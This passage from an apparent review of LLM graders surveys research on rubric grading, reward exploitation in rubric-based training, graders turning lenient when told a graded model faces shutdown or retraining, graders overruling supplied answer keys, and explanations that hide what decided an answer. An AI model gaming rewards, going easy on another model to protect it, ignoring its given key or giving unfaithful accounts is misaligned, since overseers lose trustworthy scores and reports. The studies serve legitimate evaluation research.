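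Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, against 0.681 between physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore predicts a physician's mark about as well as another physician does, but this is a weak test because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how harshly physicians marked accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so they weren't the main reason for the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but didn't rise when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore give more answers a single correct score, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

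The check also covers only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations, so it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians each wrote for a single conversation.

### Checks on criteria for a single conversation

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on criteria of this kind. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and had two physicians mark one commercial model's answer to each. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements, leaving 997 final marks. The best of nine graders, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B running without extended reasoning, had an F1 of 0.851, balanced across the two verdicts, and a kappa of 0.70. The kappa between the two physicians was 0.51 before the group settled their disagreements.

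All nine graders agreed with the final marks more closely than the physicians had agreed with each other. But this comparison favors the graders, because the final marks are less noisy than a single physician's. The best grader's score for a conversation was off by an average of 0.144, where a perfect answer scores 1. When that grader marked the same answers against the same criteria again, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

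In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with automatically generated criteria, the grader had a macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.89 between two physicians. Whether a grader "matches physicians" can therefore depend as much on how well the physicians agree with each other as on how good the grader is.

### Wrong criteria and missing ones

An accurate grader still gives a misleading score if the criteria are wrong. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench criteria that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and a rubric that awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. Translation made other criteria wrong. In one conversation about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's emergency number. The translated rubric required a Brazilian number, so the answer scored 0.51, compared with 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

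A stable ranking of models is weak evidence that the individual marks are right. In one benchmark, none of 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted one. Adapting the whole benchmark raised the average score by only 0.027 and left the ranking broadly the same. Where the conversation was unchanged, 17.7% of verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, but many of these changes canceled out.

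Criteria can also miss an error that nobody anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) took medical answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, without reference to the rubric. Twelve clinically trained reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But the rubric scores often stayed the same, and in one example a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference to the score.

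In such a case, the grader may have applied every criterion correctly. On a separate collection of 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. Among the hardest pairs, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but someone had to specify those errors in advance. Checking claims against retrieved sources caught some of the other errors, but it also flagged some original answers.

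### Turning a rubric into a program

If interpretation causes grading errors, removing it may reduce them. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses language models to translate written criteria into Python functions, one per criterion. The translation happens once, and the resulting program then scores every answer without calling a model.

A program can also express conditions that a weighted list handles badly. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can switch to a branch that rewards alternatives to penicillin and penalizes recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

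Dhole and colleagues measured how often each method gave the better of two answers the higher score. They tested nine sets of programs from three models, each with three levels of access to text-processing tools.

| Method | HealthBench | Arguments (ArgQuality) | Assistant replies (HelpSteer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
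| Best set of programs | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Worst set of programs | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per answer, compared with 1.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B. Their accuracy is harder to judge, because the best of nine sets will look good partly by luck. On HealthBench, even the best scored barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Ties count as misses, which may explain some of the scores below 0.50. The HealthBench programs used a few general criteria for the whole benchmark, so the experiment doesn't test whether a program could apply the criteria physicians wrote for each conversation.

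A program probably couldn't apply many of these criteria. It can search for "emergency room", but an answer telling the patient to stay away from the emergency room contains the same words. A tool that detects negation would catch that sentence but still miss "get someone to look at this tonight", which is good advice without the expected phrase. Deciding whether an answer "appropriately recommends urgent care" requires understanding both the advice and the patient's condition. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that programs can miss valid variations and that a model could learn to trigger the checks without meeting the criterion as intended. The generated code can also contain ordinary mistakes, such as a function that declared a maximum score of 20 when its positive parts added up to 19.

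### How grading errors distort a comparison

Suppose model A meets 60% of a benchmark's criteria and model B meets 40%. The grader passes 95% of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly passes 15% of those the answer doesn't meet. Model A's measured pass rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 63%, and model B's is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 47%. The measured gap is 16 points, while the true gap is 20.

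Write p for the true share of criteria met, s for the share of met criteria that the grader passes, and f for the share of unmet criteria that it passes. The apparent share is

q = sp + f(1 − p).

If s and f are the same for both models, the gap between their measured scores is the true gap multiplied by s − f, here 0.8. This makes the models look more alike, but the better model still scores higher as long as s is larger than f.

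A grader that treats the models differently is a bigger problem. If it wrongly passes 25% of unmet criteria for model B only, model B scores 53%, and the measured gap is half the true one. If it wrongly passes about 42% of them, the models appear equal. Self-preference could cause such a difference, as could one model writing more convincing wrong answers. The same extra leniency helps a weaker model more, because it has more unmet criteria.

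Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

For model B, the correction gives (0.53 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 40%, which is the true rate. Using model A's error rates instead would give 47.5%, so the correction needs rates measured on each model's own answers. Measuring them takes many human marks. If people mark 100 of model B's unmet criteria to estimate f, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points on f, and that alone puts a margin of about 7 points on the corrected rate.

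With weighted criteria, the formula holds for the share of points if the grader's error rates don't depend on how many points a criterion is worth. Penalties need their own calculation, because a grader that marks criteria as met too readily raises the score on credits but lowers it on penalties.

Agnoli and colleagues corrected for classifier errors when they studied the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. They used a classifier to check whether the pages a summary cited supported its statements. People reviewed 100 of the classifier's results and disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the classifier had missed. After the correction, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support.

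Small differences between models' scores need careful interpretation. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks in which two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness. A grader read the record of each agent's actions and scored each rubric item 0, 1 or 2, using a description of the behavior that earns each score. On one set of moral values, the average scores of 14 models ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27. Dong and colleagues interpret this narrow range as a sign that the models have similar values. They may be right, but a grader with a low s − f would also narrow the range.

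### Rubric scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to the same problem, each solution gets a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write like the solutions with above-average rewards. One common method calculates this advantage as

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where r_i is the reward for solution i. In mathematics, the reward can simply record whether the final answer is correct. A rubric adds credit for how the model got there.

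Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, argue that one rubric score for a whole solution is too crude. They had a model judge every step in 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. A single reward encourages the wrong steps in the first group and discourages the right steps in the second.

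Their method links each criterion to a step. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). GPT-5 wrote the rubric after comparing correct and flawed solutions. It lists three recommended steps: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 to get 10. These steps share 0.8 points, so each is worth about 0.27. The rubric also has a bonus item, which this example ignores, and deducts 1 point for a known mistake, leaving out the 2. A solution that multiplies correctly but drops the 2 when expanding gets 0.27 for the first step and −1 for the second. The method compares each step's points with those for the same-numbered step in other solutions, then adds the result to the advantage for the final answer.

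| Reward used in training | Average score, Qwen3-8B | Average score, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric points for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

(Scores are percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.)

The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. To check it, two members of the team marked 664 rubric items from 100 training solutions. The grader agreed with them on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the grader and the team members both linked an item to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. Marking by people outside the team would have been a better check.

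In a separate test on 10 solutions, repeated runs of the grader gave the same verdict on an item 98.3% of the time, so most of its disagreements with people are probably errors it would repeat. The training gains didn't depend on a strong grader, though. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B did the grading, the trained Qwen3-8B still averaged 71.0, higher than with one rubric score per solution.

A grader that is equally harsh on every solution can fail a student in an exam, but it does almost no harm in training. Adding the same number of points to every score, or subtracting them, shifts the mean reward by the same amount, so the advantage doesn't change. Leniency is harmful when it rewards something the model can learn to produce. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that graders of computer code give too much credit for tidy names and comments and too little weight to faults that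 appear when the code runs. One grader gave a codebase 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 2. Training on those scores would encourage the model to write more comments, whether or not its code worked.

Xie and colleagues believe that something similar happened in their experiment. After training with one rubric score per solution, Qwen3-8B used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per solution, up from 0.9. When trained with rewards for each step instead, it used 14.8. They also report that repetitive looping fell from 48.1% of solutions to 26.5%, and describe the more frequent looping as a way of exploiting the rubric.

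The looping rates don't establish this, because Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of its solutions before any training. The rise in self-correction phrases is better evidence, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on final answers, which might show the same rise.

Xie and colleagues also report a "Faithful Reasoning Rate", the share of solutions in which the final answer and every step are correct. It rose from 34.5% (10 of 29 solutions) to 46.7% (14 of 30), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The name is misleading because a solution can have only correct steps and still leave out what led the model to its answer.

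### When grading is the task under test

Suppose the prompt for the ice question says that another model wrote the answer, and that the developer will shut that model down if the answer scores below 4. The rubric hasn't changed, so the correct score is still 3. If the grader gives 3 without the warning and 4 with it, the researcher knows that the second score is wrong and favors the other model.

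Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Context Over Content*, although their graders gave verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" instead of rubric scores. Three graders judged the same 1,520 responses under four prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the others added a sentence saying either that the model being graded would be retrained if it scored low, that it would be permanently shut down if it scored low, or that it would be deployed to millions of users if it scored high.

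The largest changes were on subtly harmful responses. The table shows the share of these responses that each grader labeled unsafe, for prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Grader | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

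All nine changes are toward leniency, but they are not independent. Each grader's three changes are measured against the same baseline run, so an unusually strict baseline would make all three look lenient. This is most plausible for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which ran with some randomness. The experiment also didn't test adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, so the added text might have had an effect regardless of what it said.

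The graders don't seem to weigh carefully what will happen to the other model. The threat of shutdown caused less leniency than the threat of retraining for all three graders, and the prospect of deployment made graders more lenient. Gupta and colleagues had expected the opposite in both cases. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments, though it could have missed indirect references.

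The team made the subtly harmful responses ambiguous on purpose, so those responses also lack a clear correct verdict. Overtly harmful responses have one, and the share of them that graders called unsafe fell by an average of only 2.2 percentage points across the nine comparisons, rising in two. When the prompt mentioned no consequences, graders wrongly called between 9% and 14% of safe responses unsafe. Adding a consequence usually reduced that share, so the more lenient graders were also more accurate on safe responses.

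## Whether a grader follows the rubric it is given

A grader follows its rubric if its scores depend on the rubric's meaning. The score should change to match when that meaning changes, but the grader's assessment of the answer should stay the same when only the wording or numbering changes.

Accurate scores don't prove that a grader is following its rubric, because a grader that relies on a general impression is also accurate as long as the rubric happens to match that impression.

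*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) had four models score essays by English learners with a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three of the models were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse with more detail. The simplified rubric may have given the first three all the information they needed, or they may have relied on their own idea of a good essay. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. The same doubt applies to Lin's graders, since they agreed just as well without the criteria and levels.

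A better test is to change the rubric, keep the answer the same and check whether the score changes as it should. This requires answers whose correct scores differ under the two rubrics, and most of those will be partly right. Swapping the points for density and the lattice lowers the correct score of the example answer about ice, but a complete answer still earns 4 and a blank page still earns 0, so neither of those would show whether the grader applied the new rubric.

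### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a grader follows its rubric by replacing criteria with their opposites. They sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had a small model, Mistral-7B, write the reversed criteria. An answer that meets a criterion should fail its opposite, but the grader, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

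These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both, and the grader is right not to change its verdict. The same grader also did badly on an easier test, in which Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The grader's verdicts differed as they should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Either the grader was too weak to apply these criteria or some of the test material was faulty, although the team checked it by hand. Results from a single grader with 7 billion parameters can't establish Bagaria and colleagues' claim that the problem is not a limit of model capacity.

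They also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, which did better than chance. The wording would help predict even a perfect grader's verdicts, because few answers meet a criterion that demands an exact drug dose and many meet one that asks for a polite tone. The result therefore doesn't show that the grader ignored the answers.

### Replacing the answer key

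A false answer key is a cleaner test because the correct verdict is easy to work out. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four public collections and gave each one a second, false key. They then paired each key with two answers, one matching the true key and one matching the false key. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the true key is Gianluigi Buffon and one of the false keys is Jens Lehmann.

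| Key in the prompt | Answer to grade | Correct verdict | Verdict of a grader that uses only its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Pass | Pass |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Fail | Fail |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Fail | Pass |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Pass | Fail |

The last two columns are identical when the key is true. A grader that knows the answers and never uses the key can therefore be perfectly accurate on an ordinary benchmark, but its accuracy drops to zero with the false key.

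Lee and colleagues made the false keys in two main ways. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same collection. For the goalkeeper question, this was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, such as Lehmann, and the team kept only those that all thirteen graders in the study considered wrong. GPT-4o turned the short answers into full sentences, and people checked the material.

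The largest drops in accuracy came from random swaps on SciQ, a collection of science questions. The table shows six of the graders.

| Grader | Accuracy, true key | Accuracy, false key | Share of true answers it failed under the false key | Share of matching answers it passed under the false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 32.1% |
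| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |

(A perfect grader would have 100% in every column. Accuracy under the false key is the average of the last two columns, except that the published figures for the thinking version differ slightly.)

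GPT-4o marked nearly every answer wrong when the key was false. It seems to have required an answer to be both true and in agreement with the key, and no answer could be both. Llama 3.3 70B relied more on its own knowledge and marked the true answer correct 57.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 36.2%, lower than the 50% it would have had by marking every answer wrong.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable graders have the same weakness. This holds for size, since larger models in the same family were sometimes worse. But training a model to reason seems to help, though not always by much. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four collections. On SciQ, the thinking version of Qwen3 30B, which reasons at length before answering, lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. For the smaller Qwen3 4B, the thinking version lost 40.0 points and the ordinary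 version lost 44.3.

Plausible keys caused smaller losses than random ones. With plausible keys, GPT-4o lost 8.4 to 22.0 points, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.2 to 13.2.

The errors suggest that the graders' own knowledge interfered with their grading. Accuracy fell more when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and it fell less for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. In another test, which used the grader's own wrong answer as the false key, the difference in accuracy between true and false keys nearly disappeared, so the graders could compare an answer with a key. However, this test could only use questions that the grader had answered wrongly, and its beliefs about those may have been weak anyway.

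### Prompts that didn't fix it

One possible remedy is to tell the grader to use the key. Lee and colleagues tried this and three other prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the grader lost on SciQ and PopQA when the key was false. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
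| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with false keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Only the direct instruction reduced the loss in every column, and it still left a loss of 34.1 points on the science questions. Worked examples made little difference, even though they showed answers passing because they matched a false key. Asking for reasoning nearly eliminated the loss for plausible keys on PopQA but increased it for random keys on three of the four collections.

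Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which asking for reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, to find out why. In all 50, the grader had explicitly rejected the key. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false key gave the answer as Bing Russell. The grader wrote that the key was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked an answer that matched the key as wrong.

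### Is it wrong to overrule a false key?

Refusing to reward a false statement could be a virtue in a grader, since answer keys are often wrong and a teacher who had made a mistake would probably want to hear about it. Lee and colleagues reply that the grader's job in this setting is to apply the key it receives, even when the model would answer differently. They are right about the task, because the correct score is the one the rubric assigns even when its key is false. But this doesn't settle what a good grader should do when the key looks like a clerical error, as many of the random swaps do.

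The results are a stronger reply, because a grader that sensibly overruled a false key would pass the true answer, and GPT-4o failed the true answer 85.5% of the time on the science questions. On a real exam with such a key, nearly all students who gave either the true answer or the official one would lose the mark. Overruling the key also helps only when the grader is right, and a key may be more recent than the model's training data.

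The standard prompt contributed to this because it let the grader reply only with a letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. A better design would have the grader return the verdict the key requires and report separately when the key looks wrong. Someone could then correct the key and grade the answers again.

GPT-4o's 98.5% accuracy with the true keys did not predict how it would grade with false ones. Much of that accuracy could have come from science the model learned in training rather than from the keys.

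### Making 1 the best mark

Renumbering the scale should change the score a grader gives but not its assessment of the answer, whereas a false answer key changes which verdict is correct. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders by reversing the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent" while the criteria stayed the same.

To compare the two versions, they converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale:

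converted score = (lowest mark + highest mark) − s,

which is 6 − s on a scale of 1 to 5. A grader that gives a summary 4 on the normal scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, because 6 − 2 = 4. If it writes 4 again, the converted score is 2, and the grader has changed its opinion of the summary because of the numbering.

Graders also change some scores when nothing in the prompt has changed, even at a temperature of 0. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal version twice. They call the share of scores that stayed the same between the two normal runs A_floor, and the share that stayed the same between a normal run and the converted reversed run A_flip. The effect of reversing the scale is

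deficit = A_floor − A_flip.

On SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries, two of the graders had these results:

| Grader | A_floor | A_flip | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.043 |

(Kim and colleagues print 0.042 for GPT-5.4, calculated before rounding.)

Gemma-4-31B is a more reliable grader than GPT-5.4, but the numbering of the scale affects it more. Out of every 1,000 scores, Gemma-4-31B changed 23 when it repeated the normal version and 192 when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 changed 138 on a plain repeat and 181 on reversal, so most of its disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. A_flip alone doesn't show this difference, because it is about the same for both graders.

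Each of the seven graders marked five collections, giving 35 combinations. In 30 of them, the deficit exceeded 0.02, the team's threshold for a difference that matters in practice. In 25 of those 30, the confidence interval was also entirely above zero. Larger graders didn't necessarily have smaller deficits. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five collections.

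A reversed scale might be harder to use consistently, so Kim and colleagues also ran the reversed version twice for GPT-4o mini. The model's scores matched 90.2% of the time between the two normal runs, 86.6% between the two reversed runs and 65.0% between normal and reversed runs. Using the average of the first two figures as the baseline lowers the deficit only from 25.2 points to 23.4.

For six of the seven graders on SummEval, the deficit was smallest for factual consistency, which a grader can check against the source article. It was largest for coherence or relevance, which require more general judgment. This fits the earlier evidence that graders agree more with people when they have something definite to check, although GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

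### How much a reversed scale matters

Few rubrics use 1 as the best mark, although German schools do, so a model has probably seen far more scales on which a high number is good. People might also make mistakes when a familiar scale is reversed. Kim and colleagues tested no human markers, so it isn't clear whether LLM graders are unusually bad at this.

The deficit counts a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1, so it also isn't the share of scores that came out upside down. On SummEval, the rank correlation between the two directions was at least 0.82 for every grader, so the graders mostly followed the reversed scale. If they had ignored the reversal, they would have ranked the best summarization systems last. The prompts may have caused some of the remaining changes. The published normal prompt includes an instruction to reserve 5 for summaries with hardly any flaws. If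 the reversed prompt kept that sentence, its instructions contradicted each other.

Still, a score should depend only on the description attached to a number, and in most of these tests it depended partly on the number itself. A developer who always uses the normal scale won't see this effect, because they have no other scores to compare.

Averaging the normal and converted scores improved agreement with human ratings over a single normal run in 13 of 14 tests. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise, so the team also compared this mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, using four open-weight graders on the five collections. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of grader and collection. For example, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on one collection was 2.8 points higher with the mixed average than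 with two normal runs, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed runs.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a grader's verdict on one criterion can also change depending on which other criteria it is marking at the same time, even though the answer is the same. This is another reason to grade each criterion in a separate call. Hong and colleagues found that scores from their RULERS system changed less than those of other methods when they reworded the rubric or reordered its criteria. This stability is necessary for following a rubric, but it doesn't show that a grader uses the rubric at all.

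### Looking inside the grader

All of these tests change the prompt and observe how the score changes. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) instead changed the model's internal state while it graded. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Huang and colleagues asked whether these activations represent criteria such as grammar and vocabulary separately, and whether each criterion has its own influence on the score.

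The graders were 25 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been further trained to follow instructions. They graded 75 responses from an English test for university students in Taiwan. The test has three tasks, from short answers to a full essay, and its official rubrics cover six criteria, though not every task uses all six.

Huang and colleagues first used probing, which means fitting a simple statistical model to predict something from the activations. They predicted the overall human score of each response with a probe fitted to the other responses. At the best layer, the probe explained an average of 77% of the variation in scores for the full essays, 63% for the medium-length task and 43% for the short answers. It did better than chance in all 25 models for the essays, but in only 9 for the short answers.

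A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The activations might reflect how long an essay is, for example, and length might predict the human score even if the model gave it no weight. Finding out what affects the model's score requires changing the activations, a method called steering.

The team needed an activation direction for each criterion before they could steer it. They took 26 highly rated responses and had Llama 3.3 70B damage each one on a single criterion at a time, for instance by breaking the verb forms but leaving the vocabulary alone. Two trained raters, working separately, each identified the intended criterion in all 104 damaged versions. For each criterion, the team then subtracted the average activations for the damaged versions from those for the originals. The result is a direction that should represent that criterion, such as good grammar.

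Huang and colleagues then added a direction to the activations while a model graded a damaged essay. If the criteria work as separate controls, adding the grammar direction while the model grades an essay with damaged grammar should raise the score more than adding the vocabulary direction.

Which direction the team added made almost no difference. Directions for five of the six criteria raised the score, by between 0.17 and 0.36 points on average, on scales that go up to 5 or 6. But across all the comparisons, the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.0074 points (95% confidence interval 0.0036 to 0.0117), or 1.7% of the effect. Among the four criteria that moved the score and had directions the team could measure reliably, none of the 10 possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction.

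Each direction came from 5 to 12 pairs of essays, so noise could hide a real difference. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction raised the score by 0.670 points and a mismatched one by 0.605, an advantage that was larger than across all cases but still small.

### What steering can't settle

The experiment measured one overall score, not a separate mark for grammar. If a model added up separate credits for grammar and vocabulary, increasing either credit would raise the total, whether the essay was weak in grammar or vocabulary. The direction matching the damaged criterion should raise the total more only if the other criteria are already near full credit. Equal effects are therefore weaker evidence of a single shared control than they appear.

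A further check supports the idea of a shared control more directly. Huang and colleagues removed from each direction the component common to all the criteria in a task. Pushing along the remainder no longer raised the score and had about the same effect as pushing in a random direction. Most of the original effect therefore came from something the criteria share, perhaps a general sense of good writing. But when the team removed only the overlap between two criteria at a time, the remainder did raise the score, again by about the same amount whether or not the direction matched the damage.

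This resembles the halo effect. The models may have merged criteria that are separate in the test, or they may have learned a pattern already present in human marks. The 75 responses had only overall human scores, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Base models are also very different from the graders that schools and developers use. The largest one tested had about 10 billion parameters, and the median correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was only 0.41. These models hadn't learned to follow instructions, which grading with a rubric requires. Among the seven models that agreed best with people, the matching direction's advantage was still only 1.9% of the effect, but those were base models too. The experiment therefore can't show that a deployed grader lacks separate controls for each criterion.

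Finding a criterion in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model grades by it. For the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct but didn't give separate control over the score. Anyone who finds a "grammar" direction in a deployed grader would have to test how it affects the score before treating the grammar mark as a judgment of grammar.

Test designers can also build the separation of criteria into the scoring system. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into component skills and limits any rating from a language model to one of them, so the rating can affect the total only through that skill. A grader that marks each criterion in a separate call and uses software to add up the marks has a similar structure. But each call can still return a mark based on a general impression of the writing instead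 of the criterion, so the marks need the same tests as a single overall score.

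## Whether the explanation shows what decided the score

Explanation faithfulness is the extent to which the reasons a model states are the ones that determined its output. To measure it, a researcher has to find out what affected the score and then check whether the explanation mentions it. Swapping answer keys or reversing scales doesn't measure faithfulness, because these methods test only the score.

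A model's explanations can leave out a factor that affected its answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse, and described some good traits of each. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders but kept the ages and traits the same. If age and traits had decided the answer, the model should still have chosen the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most of its explanations cited age, traits or skills, and none cited gender. For example, it cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills in one explanation from the first version and the older candidate's experience in one from the second.

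Both explanations are plausible, meaning a reader would probably find them convincing. Only comparing the two versions of the question showed that they were unfaithful.

Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy. A grader that writes "I gave 4 because a colleague did" may be describing exactly what happened, even if the score is wrong and the reason is bad. Researchers who study summaries use the word in another sense, for a summary that reflects its source without adding or distorting anything. In that sense, a comment that quotes a student correctly is faithful to the student's text, whatever produced the score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses both senses, one for graders' explanations and the other in a prompt for rating summaries.

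Matton and colleagues turn their comparison into a measure. For each piece of information in a question, such as the candidates' ages, they estimate a causal effect by changing it, leaving everything else alone and measuring how far the model's answers shift. They also estimate how often the explanations imply that it mattered. Then, across all the pieces of information in the question,

faithfulness = correlation(causal effect, rate of mention).

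In the nurse example, gender has a large effect but the explanations never mention it, which lowers the correlation. This approach revealed cases in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading accounts of which medical evidence had influenced their answers.

Like any correlation, this one misses constant tendencies, such as a habit of leaving out most of what affects the score. Suppose a grader mentions a decisive note in 10% of its explanations and each of several details that have no effect on the score in 1%. The correlation is then 1, even though 90% of the explanations leave out the note.

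### How cue tests developed

Most tests of faithfulness plant a cue (information that should not affect the output) and check whether the explanation mentions it when the output changes. The method goes back at least to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied it to models that reason at length before answering. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study showed that step-by-step explanations can rationalize biased answers, and the 2025 study showed that models follow hidden hints without acknowledging them.

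How often a model acknowledges a cue seems to depend heavily on where and how the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 reasoning models from eight families, using preferences that were either stated or implied and that appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Among answers that followed the preference, the study counted how often the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to do so. In 12 of the 15 models, this happened more often when the preference was implied in the user's message than when it was stated in the tool's output. A grader might likewise acknowledge a note in its instructions but not the same note in a student's file.

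The result of a faithfulness test also depends on whether the researcher reads the model's reasoning or only its visible answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledge hints in their reasoning without mentioning them in the visible answer. A teacher who receives only a score and a comment would not see that acknowledgment.

Training or steering models to mention cues more often may not make their explanations more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to increase mentions by changing models' activations, but warns that this may only draw attention to the planted cue, without making the model more likely to report what influences it in general. Even with steering, the rate at which models used a cue without mentioning it ranged from about 0.19 to 0.77, depending heavily on the cue.

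### A cue test on the ice answer

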